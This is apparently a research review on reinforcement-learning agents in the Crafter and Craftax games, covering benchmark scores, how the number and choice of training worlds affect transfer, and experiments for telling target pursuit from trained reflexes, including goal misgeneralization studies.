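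When Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, it stopped doing this, and it collected diamonds and ate plants significantly more often. Park and colleagues' imitating network reached a Crafter score of 97.7, which also suggests that both achievements are learnable. With that score, no achievement's success rate could be below about 60%, even if the other 21 were all 100%. So in new worlds, networks can exceed the low success rates that agents reach under the standard reward.

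Discounting also bears on whether an agent pursues targets or follows trained reflexes. Kim and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.925, at which a reward 60 steps away counts for less than 1% of its value. Their agent still did better than any earlier one at a million steps, because nearly every stage from wood to iron brings its own reward. It can get through most of these stages by learning how to earn the next reward, without representing the diamond at the end. But an agent that pursued targets and discounted the future as steeply would also neglect distant diamonds and slow-growing plants.

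The iron tools give a more specific clue to whether an agent is pursuing a diamond. The sword and the pickaxe need the same materials and bring the same immediate reward, but only the pickaxe leads to a diamond, so an agent pursuing one should make the pickaxe first. At a billion steps, Naderi's agent made the sword in 90% of episodes and the pickaxe in 74%, so in at least 16% of episodes it made a sword and no pickaxe. It was not yet prioritising the diamond when it used iron. By 10 billion steps the difference had almost disappeared, perhaps only because the agent had become good enough at finding iron to make both.

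### The full game

A million steps of training in full Craftax is barely enough for agents to learn the basics. Kim and colleagues' agents reached 7.1% of the maximum return, up from the previous best of 6.6%.

Matthews and colleagues set a main challenge of a billion steps and compared five methods, with ten training runs each. Two were PPO without memory and PPO with recurrent memory (PPO-RNN). The other three gave the agent an extra reward for exploring. RND rewards observations unlike those seen earlier in training, ICM rewards situations that a learned model predicts badly, and E3B rewards observations unlike those earlier in the same episode.

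None of the exploration rewards improved the return, and E3B lowered it considerably. Matthews and colleagues suggest that the game's own rewards are frequent enough to learn from, so the extra ones may distract the agent. Memory helped. PPO-RNN, which has memory, entered the dungeon, the first floor underground, significantly more often than the other methods. All the methods mastered most of the basic achievements, but none made progress on the advanced ones, and they almost never reached the gnomish mines, one floor below the dungeon.

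Other forms of exploration might still help. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) tested RePPO, a variant of PPO that keeps the policy's actions varied without a bonus for variety. After a billion steps in Craftax, RePPO beat PPO without bonuses and was competitive with versions of PPO and RND that had them.

A low success rate does not necessarily mean that an agent lacks a skill. PPO-RNN defeated fewer zombies as it spent more time underground, and it ignored eating plants altogether. E3B, the method with the lowest return, ate plants most often. Plants ripen slowly, and eating one gives a reward of 1, while an intermediate achievement underground gives 3. PPO-RNN gave up smaller rewards for larger ones, as the reward function encourages it to do.

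Training for ten times as long made little difference. Matthews and colleagues trained PPO-RNN for 10 billion steps in four runs, and it still did not get into the mines. In both the short and the long runs, the return rose fastest towards the end and at about the same level, so they think the gradually shrinking learning rate caused the late rise.

An agent can plateau like this even when it has more left to discover. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, showed that PPO can also stall because each update changes the policy too much, given how noisy the data are. Keeping the policy closer to its previous version fixed this, as did collecting more data between updates, but tuning the learning rate did not. In Kinetix, a two-dimensional physics game, standard PPO stopped improving before ten billion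 steps, while a version with over a million parallel copies of the game kept improving up to a trillion steps. They did not report a Craftax run, so we don't yet know whether the same change would get agents into the mines.

Since then, the best results have risen slowly. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) put the record at 18% of the maximum reward. Zhu and colleagues have since reported these returns, which are averages over training runs except where they quote an earlier result:

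| Method | About 1 billion steps | About 2 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a transformer memory | 36.6 (16.2%) | 41.9 (18.5%) |
| The same agent with Zhu and colleagues' curriculum | 38.7 (17.1%) | 46.7 (20.7%) |
| Dreaming in Code, largest language model (quoted) | not given | 48.6 (21.5%) |

The two curricula choose what the agent practises, and in Dreaming in Code a language model writes the practice levels. All three methods exceed the old record at two billion steps, though plain PPO only narrowly. Even the best of them falls well short of the 79 points, or 35% of the maximum, that an agent would earn by completing every basic and intermediate achievement and nothing harder. Most of the gain from Zhu and colleagues' curriculum came from intermediate achievements, and the achievements on the deepest floors remained unsolved.

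Agents need to survive harder conditions on deeper floors, as well as explore more. The mines are dark unless the player places torches, and a gnome warrior does 4 points of damage per hit, twice as much as a zombie. By contrast, *SCALAR* reports that most of its comparison methods entered the dungeon in 80–95% of episodes, and suggests that they often found the stairs by chance because the surface map is small. Gallego's policies, which are written programs, sometimes reached the last floor.

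Agents with similar total returns can perform very differently at this depth. Zhu and colleagues compared two versions of a language-model curriculum whose agents had almost identical average returns, 43.9 and 44.0. Agents trained with the first version entered the mines in 19% of episodes and defeated a gnome warrior in 15%, compared with 10% and under 2% for those trained with the second.

### Learning failures and transfer failures

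A failure to transfer would produce a large generalization gap. Stanić and colleagues reported separate training and evaluation scores for six kinds of agent on Crafter's ordinary generator, which allows a direct check. After a million steps, each agent's two scores differed by at most 0.2 points. The larger PPO network, for example, scored 11.4% in training and 11.6% in evaluation.

The missing skills in full Craftax do not look like transfer failures either. Matthews and colleagues' agents almost never entered the mines during training, so they had not learned a way of fighting there that could fail on a new map.

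An agent's average over many worlds doesn't show whether it nearly always fails in some of them. A diamond rate of 35% could mean that the agent has about a one-in-three chance in every world, or that it nearly always succeeds in a third of worlds, perhaps those with diamonds close to the start, and nearly always fails in the rest. Researchers could distinguish between these cases by running the agent several times in each world, as Zhu and colleagues did to measure returns, and reporting the diamond results separately for each world.

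## How do the number and choice of training worlds affect transfer?

Agents trained in only a few worlds learn many things that apply only to those worlds, and they usually do better in new worlds as the training set grows. The most direct evidence from Craftax covers up to 512 training worlds, and in that range the benefit of adding worlds depended on how the agent learned. Choosing the most instructive worlds has helped less reliably than adding more. Two studies of the same selection methods reached different conclusions about whether any method works better than choosing worlds at random.

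### How many levels stop an agent memorising?

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, designed a simple platform game called CoinRun to answer this. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. Each agent trained for 256 million steps on a fixed set of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and one more agent got a new level in every episode. Cobbe and colleagues repeated the experiment five times with different training sets and used two designs of network. These are some of the percentages of levels completed:

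| Training levels | Shallow network, training levels | Shallow network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| No limit | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 levels, an agent spends an average of 2.56 million steps on each, enough to learn what to do at every landmark. The gap of about 33 points shows how much of that knowledge did not help on other levels. At 16,000 levels, the gap was under 2 points for both networks. The deeper network reached that point with far fewer levels, so the number of levels needed depends on the network as well as the game.

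Performing equally well on training and unseen CoinRun levels is also weak evidence that an agent pursues the coin. The coin is always at the far right, so an agent can complete a level by running right and avoiding obstacles, even if it doesn't represent the coin.

Cobbe and colleagues also tested agents in random mazes, where the agent sees only a 9 by 9 patch around itself, much as in Crafter. The gap was still about 12 points with 16,000 mazes and disappeared only at around 128,000. Games that hide most of the map may therefore need more training worlds than CoinRun, although one Crafter world contains far more to learn from than one small maze.

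The same pattern appeared in ProcGen, the suite of 16 games described earlier. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse et al., 2019) trained agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost every game, the agents overfitted to the small sets, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on unseen ones.

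In many of these games, agents also did better on their *training* levels once the set was large enough. What they learned on one level apparently helped them on others, since more levels should have made training harder if they were only memorising. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that easy levels prepared the agents for difficult ones.

At 300 steps per episode, an ordinary million-step Crafter run trains an agent on more than 3,000 worlds. Researchers have to limit the number of worlds deliberately to study the effect of training on fewer.

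### Up to 512 worlds in Craftax

*Preemptive Solving of Future Problems* (Carvalho, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about how people prepare for targets they have not yet been asked to reach, but it also tests artificial agents in new worlds of the full Craftax game, varying the number of training worlds. The agents trained on up to 512 world seeds, and each evaluation used a fixed sample from 10,000 others set aside for testing. There were 140 training runs, five for each combination of method and number of worlds.

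Each type of agent trained for the same number of steps regardless of the number of worlds, so agents with more worlds spent less time in each. Agents that learned with the help of a simulator trained for 1 million steps, or about 2,000 per world when there were 512 worlds. Model-free agents, which learn only from actual play, trained for 10 million steps, or about 20,000 per world with the same 512.

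All the agents learned an action-value function, Q(*s*, *a*, *g*), which estimates the future reward for goal *g*, with later rewards discounted, if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and acts well afterwards. The main goal uses the usual Craftax reward, and each achievement can also be a subgoal with its own reward. During play, the agent normally takes the action with the highest value for the main goal.

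The new method, Multitask Preplay, uses the simulator to practise things the agent could have done but didn't. It works as follows:

1. The agent plays in a training world, aiming for the main goal, and stores what happened.
2. The program picks a stored stretch of 40 steps and goes back through its states.
3. At each state, it picks a random subgoal *g′* from those the agent could complete there. If the agent walked past some iron with a stone pickaxe in hand, for example, collecting iron is one of the options.
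4. It sets the simulator to that state and plays on for 20 steps. At each step, it mostly takes the action with the highest value of Q(*s*, *a*, *g*) + 2Q(*s*, *a*, *g′*), which favours the subgoal while keeping some weight on the main goal.
5. It uses the simulated steps to update the value estimates for both the subgoal and the main goal. One network holds both, so what it learns about reaching iron can also change how it values actions in ordinary play.

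Step 5 needs a correction, because actions that were good for one goal may be bad for another. Suppose the agent turns away from the iron to fight a zombie. The reward it then collects says little about how valuable its position was for getting iron. The program normally builds its learning target backwards from the end of the stretch:

G_t = r_{t+1} + γ[λG_{t+1} + (1 − λ) max_a Q(s_{t+1}, a, g′)]

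Here γ is the discount factor, and λ, set to 0.9, determines how much the target relies on what happened next rather than on the network's own estimate. Wherever the agent took an action other than the one it currently rates best for *g′*, the program sets λ to 0, so the target ignores what happened from that point on and uses the estimate instead.

The program also reuses the real steps to learn about goals the agent wasn't pursuing. In doing so, the network might overestimate the value of an action that the agent never tries, and no experience would correct the error. A penalty therefore lowers the values of actions that do not appear in the data.

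### Preplay against Dyna and model-free learning

The main comparison was with Dyna, an older method that also learns from simulated play. Dyna starts from the same kind of stored states and uses the same simulator for the same number of steps, but every simulation aims at the main goal. The two methods also differ in how they learn from the simulations.

Two model-free baselines had no simulator. Both received the list of available subgoals and, as an extra task, predicted which subgoals would be available and completed, which can help a network form useful internal features. One made this prediction for the next step, and the other for many future steps.

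Preplay kept improving in held-out worlds as the number of training worlds grew. The model-free agents and Dyna levelled off at a lower return, and Dyna eventually started to get worse. Preplay also did better in the training worlds, so part of its advantage came from learning more from the same play. With 512 training worlds, its lead in held-out worlds was clearest for achievements that require completing several others first.

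Dyna may decline because the agent spends less time in each world. In 2,000 steps, an agent may see iron only a few times, and if it isn't yet good at getting iron, Dyna mostly simulates more unsuccessful play. Preplay can let the agent practice getting iron repeatedly after seeing it once. In CoinRun, by contrast, even agents trained on 16,000 levels averaged 16,000 steps on each, and training on more levels always improved performance in new ones. The effect of adding worlds thus depends on whether the agent still has enough time to learn from each.

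Both simulator-based methods used the game itself as the simulator, so they avoided the errors that learned world models make. Each replayed state received ten simulations of 20 steps. With the listed settings of 32 stretches per update and an update every 32 steps, that would be around 8,000 simulated steps for every real one. These agents therefore had far more practice than "1 million steps", although all of it took place in the training worlds.

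In both training and the held-out worlds, the agents also received a list of the subgoals they could complete at each moment. A language model wrote the function that generates this list from the game's rules. With the list, an agent does not have to discover that mining iron requires a stone pickaxe. When Carvalho and colleagues changed the list to show visible subgoals without checking whether the agent met their requirements, Preplay still clearly beat Dyna.

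In other variations, giving some of Dyna's simulations a random subgoal was not enough to match Preplay. Preplay helped less when its simulations ignored the main goal or updated only the subgoal's values. The agent apparently needs to learn both how to reach the iron and how reaching it contributes to the rest of the game.

Performance also fell when Carvalho and colleagues scattered objects at random instead of using the generator's usual arrangement. They attribute the drop to objects no longer appearing together in predictable ways. This fits their account that practice with one resource helps because others tend to be nearby. But scattering objects may also make the game harder for any agent, and we can't separate the two effects using one method's results alone.

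These results don't show whether the agents pursue targets. Preplay practises with explicit targets during training, which might lead its network to represent them. In a held-out world, however, it runs no simulations and takes the action its network rates highest. The earlier practice therefore affects its behaviour only through these learned ratings, which could depend on a represented target or could amount to a large collection of good responses to what is in view and on the list.

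It is also still unclear how many worlds are enough. Preplay was still improving at 512 worlds, and agents that train for a billion steps might need many more because they have time to memorise each one. When every episode had a new world, as in the standard game, Preplay completed fewer achievements per episode than the transformer world model of Dedieu and colleagues, but it had a higher geometric-mean score, so it reached a wider range of achievements at least occasionally.

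### Training in a single world

The smallest possible training set is one world. The Crafter experiment in *World Model Agents with Change-Based Intrinsic Motivation* started there, with a million steps of pre-training on one fixed seed. In this phase the agents received nothing for achievements. Their reward was

r = 1/(n(s) + n(c))

where n(s) counts visits to the current state and n(c) counts how often the most recent change in the environment has occurred. Rare situations and rare changes therefore paid best, and the program reset the counts at random moments so that the reward did not fade away.

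The agents then trained for another million steps in worlds with random seeds, using the normal Crafter reward. The pre-trained policy stayed frozen while a new one learned alongside it, and the two together determined each action. In these worlds, DreamerV3 consistently earned more reward than IMPALA, a model-free method.

This experiment does not measure how well skills from a single map transfer. It compared two learning methods, with one run of each, and by the end both agents had trained in random worlds for as long as they had in the fixed one. It also had no control that explored many worlds during pre-training. Testing the policies in new worlds immediately after pre-training would have been more direct, but a low score might still only mean that the agents had never had a reason to seek achievements.

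In a more relevant experiment, Cobbe and colleagues gave ProcGen agents the same sequence of levels in every episode. An agent moved to the next level when it succeeded and went back to the start when it failed. The agents became competent at the first several levels in most games, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing that worked on levels in general.

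A single Crafter world would probably teach an agent more than a single ProcGen level. In ProcGen, the same actions on the same level always have the same result, whereas Crafter's creatures move differently in each episode if only the map is fixed. Cobbe and colleagues found that adding randomness to the agent's actions during training in CoinRun improved its performance on new levels more than the other remedies for overfitting they tried. A Crafter map also contains many trees, caves and stretches of shore, so the agent sees slightly different examples of each.

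### Choosing which worlds to practise in

When training time is limited, it may help to spend more of it on some worlds than on others. Unsupervised environment design is the automatic choice or construction of training worlds. Its methods often look for worlds where the agent has high regret, meaning that its return is far below what the best possible policy would get. Nobody knows the best possible return in a Craftax world, so the methods use other measures in place of regret.

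Uniform sampling is the baseline. It draws every world at random from the normal generator and makes no attempt to choose.

Prioritised level replay keeps a store of promising worlds. In each round, the program randomly chooses to generate new worlds or return to stored ones, and the agent plays and learns in either case. The program scores the new worlds and adds the highest-scoring ones to the store. When it returns to stored worlds, it favours those with high scores.

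The score measures how badly the agent predicted its own rewards, as Yuan, Yin and colleagues explain in *PACE* (2026). At each step, the agent has an estimate V(s) of the discounted reward still to come. The error at step *k* is

δ_k = r_k + γV(s_{k+1}) − V(s_k)

which is positive when things go better than expected. The program adds up these errors from each step onwards, giving less weight to later ones, and averages the absolute size of the totals over the episode. A world where the agent unexpectedly finds a diamond gets a high score, and so does one where it unexpectedly dies.

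The robust variant trains the agent only on stored worlds. The agent still plays in new worlds, but only to score them. Many implementations also count only the positive totals in the score, since an agent that did better than it expected in a world may have more to gain there. The argument for the variant is theoretical. If the agent always trains on worlds with high regret, its policy should end up without serious weaknesses in any world.

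ACCEL adds editing. It takes worlds from the store, makes small random changes and keeps the edited copies that score well, so that over many rounds it can produce worlds that the generator would rarely make. Matthews and colleagues tried three kinds of edit on the surface map of Craftax:

- noise, which slightly changes the random values from which the generator builds the terrain;
- unrestricted swaps, which exchange any two different tiles, at least one of them in the 16 by 16 area around the centre, near where the agent starts;
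- restricted swaps, which allow only sensible exchanges, such as stone for ore or grass for a tree.

### The first comparison in Craftax

Matthews and colleagues trained agents for a billion steps, with ten training runs per method, then tested them in the same 20 ordinary worlds. Plain prioritised replay had the highest return and was the only method significantly better than uniform sampling. The robust variant and ACCEL with noise or restricted swaps did about as well as uniform sampling, and ACCEL with unrestricted swaps did worst.

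They offer two reasons for the robust variant's disappointing result. First, it was originally tested in small mazes, where a random generator often produces useless or impossible levels that an agent may be better off not learning from. Craftax's generator reliably makes good worlds, so the agent has little to avoid. Second, all the methods had the same number of steps, but the robust variant used some of them only for scoring, so it updated its policy less often.

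Another explanation is that the 20 test worlds came from the normal generator, the same one that uniform sampling draws from in training. Selection methods have generally helped more on test levels that differ from ordinary training levels, because they expose the agent to unusual cases that random sampling rarely produces.

The results from edited worlds also show that performance during training can be misleading. With both unrestricted and restricted swaps, agents' returns were much higher in replayed worlds than in normal ones. With unrestricted swaps, agents collected a diamond more than 30% of the time in replayed worlds but only 7% of the time in normal ones. With restricted swaps, they reached the gnomish mines in about 1% of replayed worlds and almost never in normal ones.

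This looks like the gap in CoinRun, but it probably has a different cause. Matthews and colleagues suggest that the edited worlds were easier, perhaps with more resources near the start. Swapping tiles near the centre can put a diamond a few steps from the agent, and the scoring may then favour that world because the agent gets more reward than it expected. If so, the agents had learned to mine nearby diamonds but had little practice searching for them. Testing the same edited worlds with agents trained by uniform sampling would show how much of the gap is due to the worlds. If those agents also collected diamonds 30% of the time, memorisation would explain little of it.

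### Scoring worlds by how much the agent changes

A basic problem with these methods is that a world can surprise an agent without teaching it anything. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* instead scores a practice level by its learnability, p(1 − p), where *p* is the agent's success rate on that level. Learnability is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time, and falls to zero if it always succeeds or always fails. Rutherford and colleagues had earlier found that two common substitutes for regret, including the positive-only score described above, correlate poorly with learnability. But learnability requires a clear definition of success, and an ordinary Craftax world has dozens of achievements rather than a single goal.

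PACE, the method of Yuan and colleagues, tries to measure learning itself. The agent plays in a world, and the program makes a trial update to its policy. The score is

S = (1/α)‖θ_new − θ_old‖²

where θ stands for all the numbers in the policy network and α is the size of the learning step. In other words, a world scores highly if playing in it changes the network a lot.

The score is meant to estimate how much an update improves J(θ), the policy's expected return in that world. For a small change to the network, the improvement is approximately ∇J · (θ_new − θ_old), where the gradient ∇J points in the direction in which the return rises fastest. If the update follows that direction exactly with step size α, then θ_new − θ_old = α∇J, so ∇J = (1/α)(θ_new − θ_old). Substituting this into the approximation gives (1/α)‖θ_new − θ_old‖², which is the score.

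Yuan and colleagues present this as motivation, not as an exact description of training. Real updates use a noisy estimate of the gradient, and the noise also changes the network. If the estimate is right on average, its expected squared length is ‖∇J‖² plus its total variance. A world with very erratic rewards could therefore get a high score even if the agent learns little there. The score also measures improvement in the world the agent has just played in, and the derivation does not guarantee that the same change helps in other worlds.

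PACE keeps 1,000 worlds and, in each round, replays from them with a probability of 0.7. It draws them by rank, so the top world comes up about 18 times as often as the tenth, with an adjustment for worlds it has not used recently. Yuan and colleagues compared PACE with the other methods in small mazes and in Craftax, where they trained each method for 1.07 billion steps and ran it ten times. Their version of ACCEL for Craftax used noise edits.

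| Method | Average return in 20 Craftax worlds | Share of test mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 27.7 (12.3%) | 59.9% |
| Prioritised replay | 25.4 (11.2%) | 70.1% |
| Robust prioritised replay | 23.8 (10.5%) | 65.0% |
| ACCEL | 22.7 (10.0%) | 65.0% |
| PACE | 31.2 (13.8%) | 82.8% |

PACE had the highest return in 17 of the 20 Craftax worlds and beat uniform sampling in 18, so its lead did not come from a few favourable worlds. Returns still varied between worlds, and agents trained by uniform sampling averaged 33.7 in one and 19.3 in another.

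Every selection method beat uniform sampling on the 12 test mazes, which differed from the randomly filled mazes used in training. This result fits the explanation that Matthews and colleagues gave. The Craftax test worlds were in-distribution because they were drawn at random from the game's generator, although Yuan and colleagues describe both tests as out-of-distribution.

Plain replay beat uniform sampling in 2024, but in this Craftax comparison uniform sampling was ahead in 17 of the 20 worlds. An unlucky choice of maps is therefore unlikely to explain the reversal. The settings are a more likely cause, since both studies built on the same code library. Returns in a given world also typically varied more between training runs with plain replay (3.7 points) than with uniform sampling (2.2 points).

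The size of PACE's advantage is uncertain too, because Yuan and colleagues used the same 20 worlds to choose settings and to report results. Their search covered six store sizes, five replay probabilities and seven settings for how strongly to favour high-ranked worlds, or 210 possible combinations. Uniform sampling has none of these settings, so it had less to gain from the search. Testing on new worlds would show how much of the 3.5-point lead remains. The paper's summary figures are also inconsistent. PACE has a normalised score of 0.694 in the main text, with robust replay second, but 0.750 in the appendix, with uniform sampling second.

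Like plain replay, PACE learns from both newly generated and stored worlds. The robust variant and ACCEL do not, and they came last in Craftax. PACE's lead over those two may come partly from this difference, not only from its new score, so comparing it with plain replay and uniform sampling is more informative.

Larger gains over ordinary training have come from the curricula described earlier, which more drastically change what the agent practises. Zhu and colleagues reproduced Dreaming in Code with a different language model writing the levels, and tested it in the same 1,024 worlds as their own curriculum. The reproduction averaged 48.8 (standard error 1.2) and their curriculum averaged 46.8 (standard error 0.3). With only three training runs each, these results can't show which is better.

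The three runs of the reproduction again had similar returns, but their agents learned different skills. In two runs, with returns of 50.9 and 48.6, agents defeated a gnome warrior in 37% and 27% of episodes, respectively. In the third, whose return was about 46.7 (inferred from the average of the three runs), agents entered the mines in 22% of episodes but defeated a gnome warrior in only 0.1%.

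## What would distinguish pursuing a target from a trained reflex?

An agent that pursues a target should change its behaviour when the target moves or the usual route closes, whereas a trained reflex should stay the same as long as the agent's surroundings look the same. The two can rarely be told apart in ordinary play. In simpler games, researchers have put the reward in places where it never was in training, and the agents often navigated skilfully to somewhere other than the reward.

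### Two explanations of the same play

The reflex explanation requires only a long list of conditional responses, not memorised routes. The list might include collecting wood when a tree is ahead and wood is low, making a pickaxe when a table is nearby and the agent has wood but no pickaxe, and walking towards grey terrain when it is in view and the agent has a pickaxe. Although none of these responses involves a diamond, following them in turn takes the agent most of the way to one, because each response creates the conditions for the next. They also work on every map from the same generator.

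The alternative is that the agent represents something it has not reached yet and chooses actions because they lead there. The main argument for this is that a network has limited capacity, so training may favour a solution that uses less of it. Suppose there are 20 things to reach and 50 kinds of terrain to cross. A list with a separate response for every combination needs 1,000 entries, while an agent that represents its target separately from its knowledge of terrain needs only 70. Representing the target also lets an agent that stops looking for iron to get a drink resume the search afterwards, even if no sign of iron is in view.

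Crafter weakens this argument by keeping the inventory on screen. Naderi and colleagues' agent has no memory, so it can't carry a target from one step to the next, yet it reliably unlocks 20 achievements. It might still infer a target at each step from its inventory and view. In *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning*, a simple classifier given a PPO agent's internal activations predicted which of 22 achievements would come next with 44.9% accuracy, though usually with low confidence. The inventory alone would be enough for some of these predictions, and the result doesn't show that the agent uses the information.

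Psychologists face the same problem with animals. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that goals, unlike habits, combine flexibly with new knowledge. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching helps will start to stretch. The standard test for distinguishing goals from habits is outcome devaluation. As *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes, the experimenter trains an action that earns some outcome, then makes the outcome worthless. The action stops if it was goal-directed and continues if it was habitual.

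### Why more ordinary worlds don't help

Policies that act alike under the usual rules get the same returns in any number of held-out worlds, as in the earlier example of gathering wood for a table. A researcher can tell them apart only by creating situations outside the training distribution or examining the network's internals.

One might hope to measure goal-directedness from behaviour anyway. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score for how much better we can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it seeks a given outcome than by assuming that it acts at random. In their example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction based on the cheese gives that direction a probability of 0.8, so its average log-probability is

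0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

A random guess gets ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69.

This makes goal-directedness a matter of degree, which seems right, but a mouse that turned towards any smell of cheese would score the same as one that planned its route. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score depends on the situations the agent meets. They suggest that interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones that fit the agent's behaviour only in familiar conditions.

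Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. They ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, and whether it would still want the cheese if it could only eat it later. In Crafter, we could likewise ask whether an agent is after a diamond, a white tile or the next reward. This is a good objection to a yes-or-no verdict, but it has less force against an experiment that compares specific predictions. A researcher can test whether the agent goes to a white tile that isn't a diamond without first settling what a goal is.

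Flexibility itself comes in parts. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review of how brains and machines learn to predict, discusses agents with a successor representation. Such an agent stores M(s, s′), roughly how much time it expects to spend in each state s′ after starting from s, and separately the reward R(s′) in each state. It values its position as

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

If the reward moves, the agent can update R and adapt quickly, but if a path closes, M is out of date and the agent has to relearn it. Passing a test with a new target therefore doesn't guarantee passing one with a new route. An agent that simulates its options with an accurate model can handle both changes.

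### A diamond across the water

Suppose a Crafter agent carrying some stones stands on the shore of a lake and sees a diamond on the far side. It could cross, since Hafner found that DreamerV2 learned to build bridges over lakes during a run of 50 million steps. If the agent has an iron pickaxe, it should cross whether it is pursuing the diamond or following a trained reflex. If it has no iron pickaxe, an agent pursuing the diamond should make one first. A simple reflex would send it across to hit the diamond without effect, but a reflex that also depends on having the pickaxe would send it to mine iron, just as pursuit would.

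Changing the situation further gives clearer predictions:

| Change | If the agent pursues the diamond | If it follows trained reflexes |
|---|---|---|
| The pickaxe disappears | It makes another and returns to the diamond | It carries on across, or turns to whatever resource is in view |
| Something blocks the route | It finds a way round, even if that means first moving away | It heads for the diamond and gets stuck, unless it often met this obstacle in training |
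| The diamond has a new colour | It approaches if it still recognises a diamond | It approaches if the new colour still triggers the response |
| An instruction says to fetch coal | It leaves the diamond and looks for coal | It continues towards the diamond |

The missing pickaxe is a fairly weak test, because every episode starts without one and making one is familiar. A better test would compare how often the agent replaces a lost iron pickaxe when it has seen a diamond and when it hasn't. A second iron pickaxe earns no reward, and its only special use is mining diamonds, so a higher replacement rate after seeing a diamond would be evidence of pursuit. An agent without memory could pass only while the diamond stayed in view.

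The new colour mainly tests recognition, and an agent could fail that test under either explanation. The instruction to fetch coal is the most direct test, but ordinary Crafter agents have no input for instructions. Setting the diamond's reward to zero wouldn't work either, since a frozen policy normally doesn't receive the reward as an input. Training the policy further with the new reward might give it a new reflex. The test needs a goal-conditioned agent, one that receives its target at the start of the episode.

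An agent could also fail any of these tests because it lacks a skill. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore starts with ordinary tests of ability. Here, that would mean checking that the agent can bridge a lake before treating its stopping at the shore as evidence about whether it pursues a target.

### Four kinds of test

These changes, and the option of looking inside the network, suggest four kinds of experiment:

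- Changed surroundings. The researcher alters the world so that the usual response no longer leads to the target. Stanić and colleagues built a set of Crafter variants, CrafterOOD, with unfamiliar objects and numbers of objects.
- Removed information. The researcher hides something and sees whether behaviour depends on it. In the video game Pong, the opponent's paddle tracks the ball's height. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) shows an agent with a perfect score that moves the wrong way and misses the ball once the opponent's paddle is invisible.
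- Altered internal inputs. The researcher edits the network's activations and leaves the world alone. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) did this with an agent that solves box-pushing puzzles. Adding the internal code for "never step here" to certain squares made the agent form and carry out a different, worse plan.
- Reassigned targets. The researcher keeps the world the same and gives the agent another target, as *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) does in Craftax.

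### Skills that transfer and targets that don't

The best-known experiment with changed surroundings used CoinRun, the platform game whose coin is always at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on varied levels with the coin in its usual place, then moved it to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin.

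This is called goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but appears to pursue something other than what its reward was for. The agents had become skilful by training on varied levels, but they had not learned what the reward depended on. Varying the coin's position helped. Agents missed the coin far less often when it was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels, and higher shares helped more.

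Even the agents that had only seen the coin at the end did not ignore it completely. They collected it somewhat more often than a policy that ignored the coin would by accident, according to a calculation by Langosco and colleagues.

It isn't clear that "run right" counts as a target. In another test, the agent could pass through the wall at the end of the level, and it kept going in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. This rules out the wall as its target, but we would also expect this behavior from a reflex to press right and jump over things. A maze experiment gives better evidence of pursuit. Agents trained with cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner in new mazes when the cheese was elsewhere. Walls can force a detour on the way to a corner, so a fixed preference for moving up and right would often fail.

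The misplaced target can also be partly right. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a collection of such cases, includes a small survival game in which agents gather apples and pick up shields against monsters. Some agents were trained in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around. In longer episodes, after the monsters were gone, these agents shifted somewhat from shields to apples, but less than agents trained in 200-step episodes.

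It is hard to guess in advance which feature of a target an agent will learn to pursue. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line, then offered a yellow gem and a red line, and the agents chose the gem 89% of the time. Brown and Young (2026) found in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that shape usually mattered more than colour. They trained 108 agents to reach one or two kinds of object in mazes and tested them on 276 pairs of objects, including unfamiliar ones. The choices were fairly consistent, since giving each object a single score per agent was enough to predict which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of pairs left out of the fitting. This is more consistent than one might expect from agents outside their training conditions, but a reflex to approach objects in proportion to how closely they resemble the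 old target would produce the same pattern.

### Training against the wrong target

If a few levels with a misplaced coin can correct an agent, a training method that finds such levels should help. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) calls a level distinguishing if an agent could pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly on the right one. In a non-distinguishing level, an agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly also does perfectly on the right one.

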